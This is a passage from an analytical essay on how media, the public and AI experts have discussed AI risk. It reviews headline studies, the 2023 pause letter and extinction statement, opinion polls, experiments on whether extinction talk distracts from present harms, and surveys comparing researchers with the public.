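These counts give an article about the end of the world the same weight as one that mentions it only in the last paragraph. Headlines are a better guide to prominence. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and drew themes from reading them. They placed 37% under "impending danger" and 26% under explanation, such as what a chatbot is or what a new feature does. Another 13% described benefits, and 11% failures or misuse. They report no measure of agreement between coders.

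The 37% covers headlines about any severe disruption, so it gives only limited support to the complaint about doom. One example is a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Another, from *The Independent*, is "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'". The share of headlines about human extinction can't exceed 37% and may be far lower. Alarm also appeared outside the tabloids. Danger featured in 47% of headlines in *The Times* and 29% in the *Daily Mail*, though the sample included only about thirty headlines from the *Mail*.

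The *Independent* headline also shows why warnings are hard to separate from promotion. Musk's fear of annihilation appears in a story about a product he was about to launch. Coders could correctly count the headline as either a warning or business news, depending on whether they were looking for danger or industry announcements.

Some vivid comparisons may also have an outsized effect, because a single one can set the tone of an article that is otherwise about regulation or jobs. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study in which all three newspapers examined had likened AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

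Roe and Perkins stopped collecting news coverage on 30 May 2023, and Ryazanov's team stopped a day later. A widely reported one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction came out on 30 May, so both studies miss nearly all the coverage that followed. The two papers by Allaham's team include that coverage, along with many quieter months.

### Who gets quoted

The evidence that executives dominate AI news dates from 2018. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. According to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities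 and six times as many as government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives and other senior managers. Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

The researchers were troubled by companies' self-interested praise of AI. They found that journalists often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do, for problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether AI was the best solution. So the best evidence that executives set the terms of coverage comes from a period when they were mainly promoting AI. The finding that 12% of articles mentioned Musk doesn't contradict this, because an article could mention him without quoting him, and he talked about cars and rockets as well as AI's dangers.

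The Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, examined which AI researchers appeared in British and American news. According to Ryazanov and colleagues' summary, the ten most cited researchers took up 70% of the media space, women made up only 6% of the sample, and journalists favoured experts with industry ties over those at universities. The reporters were a small group too. In another study they review, one journalist had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets. A few people's contacts and interests could therefore noticeably affect whose fears reached the public.

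In their own data, quotation and other reported speech became more common after ChatGPT, as did references to people in charge, including lawmakers and national leaders as well as company heads. The team did not count how often these people gave the warnings. Neither did Allaham's team, which recorded the risks in each article but not who raised them. Combining the 33% from 2018 with the 7.2% from 2022 to 2024 can't show how often executives give the warnings, since they may be over-represented among the people who warn of extinction or may leave that to academics. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, still describes large-scale research on the subject as a relatively small field.

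The common claim therefore looks wrong as a description of the ordinary AI story, which was more likely to be about a product, a job or a fake video than about extinction. A narrower version could still be true, because executives may have been the main sources in the small share of stories that discussed extinction, and those stories may have had the biggest headlines.

### What the counts leave out about readers

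Small shares can still add up to regular exposure. Someone who read one story a day from the 16,312 that reported harms would come across existential risk about twice a month. Article counts don't show whether that would frighten, bore or amuse them.

Fast and Horvitz came closest to checking how news coverage relates to public fears about AI. They trained software on their labelled newspaper paragraphs and ran it on comments about AI that Reddit users had posted from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control rose there much as it had in the newspaper. This suggests that the trend extended beyond one newspaper, but it doesn't show that the newspaper caused the rise on Reddit, because Reddit users and journalists had heard the same remarks from Musk and Hawking and could watch the same films. To find out how headlines affect people's fears, researchers have to show different headlines to similar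 groups and compare their answers, as some later did with headlines about extinction.

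## The extinction statement of 2023 and the claim that it distracts from present harms

In the spring of 2023, two groups of signatories brought the idea that AI could end humanity into mainstream news. Within days, critics replied that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Two political scientists tested part of this claim in 2024.

### A pause letter and a single sentence

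The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 was much more demanding than the mild one it had organised in 2015. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

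The letter contains four rhetorical questions about what society should allow. Two are about machines replacing people and the loss of control over civilisation. The other two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, which many people would consider immediate harms. The signatories also wanted watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm.

Musk signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Berkeley AI professor Stuart Russell, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Some people on the early list had not signed, which Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* called an embarrassment for a group worried about deception by AI. Platformer also cited a Forbes report that Musk, who had AI ambitions of his own, was the institute's main funder. Semafor's *New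 petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble explains that people who worried about the most severe risks found it difficult to say so, and that a short text might help.

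The statement contains no demand that anyone stop doing anything, which probably explains why the heads of three leading laboratories could sign it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, a former president of Estonia, and professors who study pandemics and climate change, and it notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories on the day of the release. Executives got the headlines but were a minority of the signatories. More than 100 were professors of AI, according to Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023).

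### Who agreed with the sentence

The statement was short enough for pollsters to quote in full. YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023, and 70% agreed with it. The AI Policy Institute, a new advocacy group, commissioned the poll and announced the results alongside its own launch in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The group said the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". Its press release gave inconsistent figures for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, with 83% in one place and 86% in another.

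Harvard students were less convinced. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) is based on a questionnaire sent to all of the university's undergraduates in April 2024. Of the 326 who replied, 273 passed an attention check, and about 40% of these agreed with the extinction statement.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the figure for students at an elite university with the national figure, but warn that the surveys differ in population, timing and context. The gap therefore may not mean that the students worry less about extinction than the country does, and age may account for part of it. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the same statement to 2,407 American adults from an opt-in panel and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated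 that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, with people aged 18 to 24 the most likely to disagree.

The Harvard students could also answer "neutral", so the 60% who did not agree were not all opposed. Public First, a British polling company, tested the wording in the United Kingdom and found that 48% agreed, 12% disagreed, and the remaining 40% did neither.

The make-up of the Harvard sample probably raised the level of agreement. A student AI safety group helped with the survey, computer science students were over-represented, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree. Kestin and Soares got a very different figure on the same campus in March 2026. They surveyed people who had come to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of the 89 whose answers they could match agreed with the sentence before the talk.

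People can agree with the statement without thinking much about the risk. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 68% said that in daily life they worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15%, and a long tail of high answers raised the mean to 26%, so campaigners and sceptics could each cite a figure from the same question to support their view. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected American polls, reports that most people agree with the statement yet rank AI below nuclear war and pandemics when they compare specific threats. When the Harvard students described their biggest concerns in their own words, nine answers were about extinction and 44 were about lost jobs.

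### The case that extinction is a distraction

The pause letter listed a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of very large language models, among its evidence that AI poses "profound risks". On 31 March, the paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected this use of their work in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse, and named three harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread oppression and pollute public information, and a few people gather power.

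Gebru and colleagues also objected to describing AI as a "powerful digital mind". If people think of the machine as an agent, they may blame it for what its makers did. A company that builds a biased hiring system, for example, would prefer the public to discuss what "the AI" decided. They therefore wanted laws that make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do.

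Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the continuing harms. Its signatories asked about propaganda and demanded watermarks, a proposal that Gebru and colleagues welcomed. But the letter does not mention the workers who filter violent material for AI companies or the artists whose work the companies used. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* took a middle position, agreeing that misinformation, effects on work and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

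Bender made the argument again in Scientific American with Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru's, in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". The February 2024 print edition titled it more bluntly, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care as real harms. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that misdirects "regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Because Bender co-wrote both texts, they express one school's view and are not two separate findings.

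Part of Hanna and Bender's case rests on their comparison of language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, with no understanding and no ability to reason. If that were right, extinction by AI would be imaginary. But the comparison has become harder to defend. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could cite AI systems good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and others that had contributed new results in theoretical physics. The list of present harms does not depend on the comparison, though, and more capable systems could make several of those harms worse.

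*Nature* made the argument in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called existential risk a fearmongering narrative and likened it to a magician's sleight of hand. They added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, a charge that others have since developed. Bender was still making the distraction argument in May 2026. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that AI companies are in effect saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit labour.

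### Price's answer to Nature

Huw Price developed his principle of "big bang, low bar", mentioned earlier in connection with Andrew Ng's joke about overcrowding on Mars, as a reply to *Nature*, first in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so much worse than a false alarm. Price argues that, by the same reasoning, setting aside a warning of extinction requires far stronger evidence than keeping an eye on it. *Nature*'s editors did not have that evidence, and several leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

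Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. Price bases a tolerable level of risk for AI on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in ten million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Even at that level, multiplying the probability by the eight billion people alive gives an expected loss of 800 lives.

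Such calculations face a well-known problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a big enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, anyone can justify any demand by inventing one. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are "very far from tiny", so the argument doesn't need minute probabilities. This is a fair answer to *Nature*'s dismissive tone, but it makes the argument depend on trusting those experts, and he acknowledges that there are eminent researchers on both sides.

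His principle shows that the risk of extinction deserves some attention, but not that it can get this attention without taking any from present harms, which is the point the critics dispute. Price answers them that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, that decisions made now will limit later ones, and that handling the risks together wastes less. Price concedes, though, that time and money are limited and that somebody has to choose how to use them. Brauner and Chan also argued in 2023 for talking about both kinds of risk.

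### Attention, money and lawmakers' time

The distraction hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The most carefully tested claim is that members of the public who hear about extinction become less concerned about bias, fraud or lost jobs. This need not happen, because people's total concern is not fixed, and an alarming story about one danger of AI might make them more suspicious of the whole technology. If the story does displace another concern, that concern could be unrelated to AI.

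Research money is more obviously limited, because a foundation can spend a dollar only once. But funders of work on extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, for example, rather than studies of biased software. Individual grants prove little either way. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after both the letter and the statement, but nobody knows what it would have given in 2023 without the extinction statement.

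Hanna and Bender were most concerned about lawmakers' time, since a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue superintelligence has less time for wage theft. The record for 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous systems. When Britain held an international AI Safety Summit the following month, three of its four round tables on risk were about extreme dangers. The organisers argued that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That may have been sensible, but a critic could reasonably answer that those bodies get less attention than a summit does.

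### The experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, an opt-in panel. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not quietly change them after seeing the results.

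In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in topic but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

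In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. They call this measure capability, but came to think that it combined how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, that May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions, using both the 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales for capability.

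The table shows how much difference the existential headlines made. A change of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
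| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
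| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The last column adjusts the p-values because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so when there is no real effect, a test gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. If none of the 69 effects were real, they should expect three or four false alarms, and if the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one would be 97%. The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The table uses a less strict adjustment, which still raises a p-value of 0.02 to 0.22.

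The existential headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and that result survived the adjustment in both studies that used the scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also went up, though only one of those rises survived the adjustment. If the distraction hypothesis were right about ordinary readers, these ratings should have fallen.

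The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that harms such as bias and misinformation would matter less if they happened. The effect may be real, since an unfair loan decision can look small beside human extinction, and this contrast is close to what the critics had in mind. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but it differs too little from 0.049 to justify dismissing the result.

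A better reason for doubt is that the larger Study 3 did not replicate the drop in Study 2. Its figures show a small rise of 0.11 points and imply a margin of error of about 0.3, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with them. But half the participants in Study 2 were British, and none in Study 3 were. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen example of each type of harm, while those in Study 3 rated every example. An effect confined to Britain, or to people who see a single example, remains possible.

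In Study 3, every group rated immediate harms above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact. The paper's title, which says that existential narratives "do not distract", slightly overstates these results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

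### What five headlines cannot show

The participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, whereas people who follow the news see such stories for years, forget most of them, and may slowly form an idea of what "AI risk" means. Many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably also heard about the extinction statement before, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen similar coverage. If a year of that coverage had shifted everyone's priorities, all four groups would have shifted together, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

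Ratings, like other prompted questions, also let people say they are worried about everything. A question that forced a choice, such as how to divide a fixed budget between present harms and extinction risk, would come closer to what the critics mean by attention. Panel members' answers also don't show how a senator's staff choose the subject of a hearing. Staff respond to lobbyists, donors, colleagues and the news as well as to voters, and they can schedule only a limited number of hearings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis, but they hardly bear on the form that Hanna and Bender cared about most.

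### The statement of 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which is nearly as short as the 2023 sentence but includes a demand. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in".

The list of names was very different from those of 2023. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report, led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, the actor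 Stephen Fry and five Nobel laureates. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who all signed the extinction statement, are not among the notable signatories Hardin lists. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and the public count later passed 134,000.

The organisers' introduction to the statement, on the Future of Life Institute's site, also mentions people becoming economically obsolete and losing their civil liberties, and it lists both before extinction. When he signed, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". For him, at least, present harms and the risk of extinction were part of one complaint against the same companies.

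The institute published a poll at the same time to show that the public agreed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults, recruited by text message and through an online panel, between 29 September and 5 October. It found that 64% wanted development of superhuman AI stopped, at least for now. Transformer, which discloses funding from the institute, reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that 30% said it should never happen and 34% would allow it only once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

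Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and had been told that many researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman systems might take only months or weeks. Few Americans would have had this in mind without the poll, so the 64% reflects opinions formed partly on the spot. Some answers were also contradictory. Among respondents who worked in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have backed both.

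In a poll of the public that listed reasons not to build superhuman AI, 66% called possible extinction a good reason, and 65% said the same about power concentrating in whoever builds it. Gebru and colleagues had accused the pause letter of ignoring that second danger.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the poll by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who weren't sure and about 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

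## Three surveys that compared AI experts with the public

Most polls about the extinction statement surveyed only the public or students, so they can't show whether people who work on AI see its dangers differently. Three research teams compared experts with the public, and all three found that experts expected far more good from AI than the public did, but that both groups worried about much the same harms.

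### How the teams found their experts

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts for Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed the adults in August 2024 through a standing panel that it recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Of the panel members Pew approached, 91% took part, but only 11% of those invited had responded to the original recruitment survey, 73% of those had agreed to join, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. The overall response rate was therefore about 3%. Pew could partly correct for these losses by weighting the answers to match official population statistics.

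Pew listed people who had spoken or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, including large research meetings, trade shows and a conference on fairness. It emailed 7,933 people who seemed to live in the United States, and 1,013 had completed the survey by the end of October 2024, a response rate of 12%. The first invitations brought few replies, so Pew waited for the autumn term and added a $25 gift card. Of those who responded, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university, and 40% were students. No population statistics exist for AI experts, so Pew can't tell whether the whole field looks like this or whether, say, company engineers were more likely to ignore the email. It therefore left the experts' answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the people who responded.

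The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues collected answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. The team released a first report in 2025 and a paper in March 2026. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 5.3% of those invited finished it. The team did not survey the public itself, but reused questions from British surveys of 2023, chiefly one by the Office for National Statistics, and compared the results. The respondents worked in 92 countries, so differences between countries could be mistaken for differences between experts and the public. The team checked whether researchers based in Britain answered differently from the rest and found no substantial difference.

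*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) had the fewest experts of the three surveys. The team, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, emailed about 450 researchers, many from their own networks, and asked them to pass the invitation on. The final expert sample was 119 academics, of whom 77 were in Germany and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. A commercial panel supplied the public sample for about one euro per person. The abstract gives that sample as 1,110 people, but 1,354 were recruited and 254 excluded, which leaves 1,100.

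Academics made up most of the experts in all three surveys. Few or no founders and big investors took part, so the surveys measure the views of people who study and build AI rather than those of the technology elite.

### The gap over benefits

Pew's experts were much more hopeful than the public about nearly everything except politics and the news.

| Pew's question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
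| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will be good for elections | 11% | 9% |

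Hostility to AI only partly explains the public's low figures. A third of American adults expected AI's effects on the country to be equally good and bad, and another 16% weren't sure. The experts were also more pessimistic than the public about some jobs, including lawyers and truck drivers. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce employment, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may have known more about self-driving vehicles in 2024.

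In O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, as did 57% of the British public. The 87% includes researchers who saw an even balance, so the share who thought the benefits were greater is smaller. The two groups differed more when asked about benefits alone, with fewer than 1% of researchers saying AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

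### How much weight risk carries

The Aachen study tried to separate three reasons a person might dislike a technology: she expects little good from it, she expects a lot of harm, or she minds a given amount of harm more than other people do. Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars, teaching students or destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely the scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall, which the team called "value". The team then converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

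They then averaged each person's ratings and looked for the formula that best predicted value from risk and benefit. A regression does this by choosing the numbers that make the squared errors of the predictions as small as possible. The weight on risk is the number of points by which value falls when risk rises by one point and benefit stays the same. For the public and the experts the formulas were:

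Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

A point of risk cancelled about half a point of benefit (0.51) for the German public and about a third of a point (0.31) for the AI academics. These ratios are the weight on risk divided by the weight on benefit.

In the scenario where AI "decides on medical treatments", the public rated the risk at 45.9 and the benefit at 5.8. The public's formula starts at −3.6, subtracts 16.6 points for the risk and adds 4.1 for the benefit, which predicts a value of −16.1. The public's actual rating was −15.1. The experts rated the risk at 12.8 and the benefit at 55.1. Their formula has its own starting point, subtracts 2.5 points for the risk and adds 34.3 for the benefit, which predicts a value of 21.7. Their actual rating was 38.5. The prediction is further off for the experts because the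 formula describes how people judge AI on average, not how they judge any single scenario.

Putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit through the experts' formula gives −15.4, almost the same as before. The experts' formula gives risk less weight but starts from a lower baseline, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The results are also close for the averages across all 71 scenarios, where the public's ratings give −19.8 with their own formula and −20.1 with the experts'. The lower weight experts give to risk, which Brauner and colleagues stress, therefore accounts for hardly any of the gap in how much the groups liked AI. The gap comes mainly from disagreement about what AI would do, especially its benefits. The groups' average ratings differed by 20.5 points for benefit and 15.4 for risk, and a point of benefit had about twice the weight of a point of risk even in the public's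 formula.

The difference in weights is also uncertain. With only 119 experts, their weight on risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.31. The team also repeated the analysis with scenarios instead of people as the unit, which in effect tested whether riskier scenarios were less popular. The weights on risk were then nearly equal, at 0.50 for the public and 0.48 for the experts.

Careless answers may also have affected the public's averages. On a scale where −100 is as bad as possible, the public rated the destruction of humanity −43, and the experts rated it −81. Some panel members probably clicked without reading, which pulls averages towards the middle. That is likelier than the German public being so unconcerned about human extinction. Brauner and colleagues interpret the wider spread of the experts' ratings as a sign of more nuanced judgment, but part of it may be due to the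 experts answering more carefully.

### People who expect both

People who rate a technology as riskier tend to rate it as less useful, although a technology can be both dangerous and useful, as many powerful medicines are. One explanation from psychology is that people start with a general feeling about a technology and adjust both ratings to fit. In the Aachen data, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the experts, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Experts were thus more able or willing to see AI as both dangerous and useful.

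Bao, Calice and Brossard found much the same in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), which compared a survey of 2,352 AI scientists with a survey of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 40.9% of the scientists were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, against 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, but that was still far more than the public's 4.4%. The public more often fell into the sceptical group (25.3% against 9.5%) or the "ambiguous" one (45.9% against 28.8%).

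Critics of the technology elite find it suspicious that people who build AI also call it dangerous. This looks less strange if it is the most common outlook among AI scientists, most of whom have no company to promote. But such surveys cover broad social risks, such as lost privacy and jobs, and scientists who worry about these don't necessarily agree with warnings of extinction.

### Similar lists of harms

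When the London team offered a list of ways AI could hurt people, researchers and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact. Pew's results are similar. Among its experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. In the Aachen survey, the public's and experts' value ratings of the 71 scenarios had a correlation of 0.86, so the two groups generally disliked the same scenarios most.

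Jobs are the big exception. In Pew's survey, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, and job loss ranked lowest among the experts' concerns. The groups also differed on whether AI will weaken connections between people, with 57% of the public and 37% of experts highly concerned. Even when both groups rank harms in the same order, they can disagree about how bad AI is overall. In the London comparison, 28% of the British public and 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

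The Aachen experts were particularly doubtful about the most extreme scenarios. They rated the likelihood of AI destroying humanity within ten years at −76, near the bottom of the scale, while the public rated it at −20. For AI that humans can no longer control, the experts' rating was −24 and the public's was +18. Because of the ten-year limit, someone who thinks extinction possible in forty years could still have given the lowest rating.

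Experts and the public differed much less on regulation than on benefits. *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Pew's finding that 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of experts) or that companies would develop and use it responsibly (59% and 55%). These results weaken the suggestion that demand for regulation comes mainly from firms that want to shut out rivals, because most of Pew's experts worked at universities.

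Many experts also felt that AI was being imposed on them. Among experts, 57% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 46% said they had little or no control. Among the public, the figures were 55% and 59%. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, suggested a reason in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin: people chose to use the internet and smartphones, but they often don't know when they are dealing with AI.

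### Men, women and company employees

Experts sometimes differed among themselves as much as countries or parties did in other polls. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Male experts were also more likely to be more excited than concerned (53% against 30%) and to expect a personal benefit (81% against 64%). Female experts were more likely to want more control over AI in their lives. Among the general public, men were also more likely than women to expect AI to be good for the country, but the gap was 10 points rather than 27. In the London survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry.

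The shortage of women among Pew's experts can't explain the gap between experts and the public. If half the experts had been women, and the women had answered like those who took part, the share expecting AI to have a good effect on the country would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

The interest critique predicts that people paid by companies will view AI more favorably. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. In the London team's survey, company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much. But Pew's company experts were only 8 points more hopeful than its academics about AI's effect on the country (63% against 55%), and the academics were 38 points more hopeful than the public. Company salaries may explain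 some of the experts' optimism, but not most of it. Academics also have grants and careers invested in AI, and people who expected it to do mostly harm might have chosen another field. The surveys can't show how much of the optimism comes from what experts know and how much from what drew them to the subject.

### Three per cent and five per cent

The best-known result of the London survey comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 answers. After topic-finding software proved unhelpful, one researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. The team discussed these, cut them to 51 and sorted all the answers by hand, giving some two or three labels. They report no measure of whether two people would have labelled an answer the same way.

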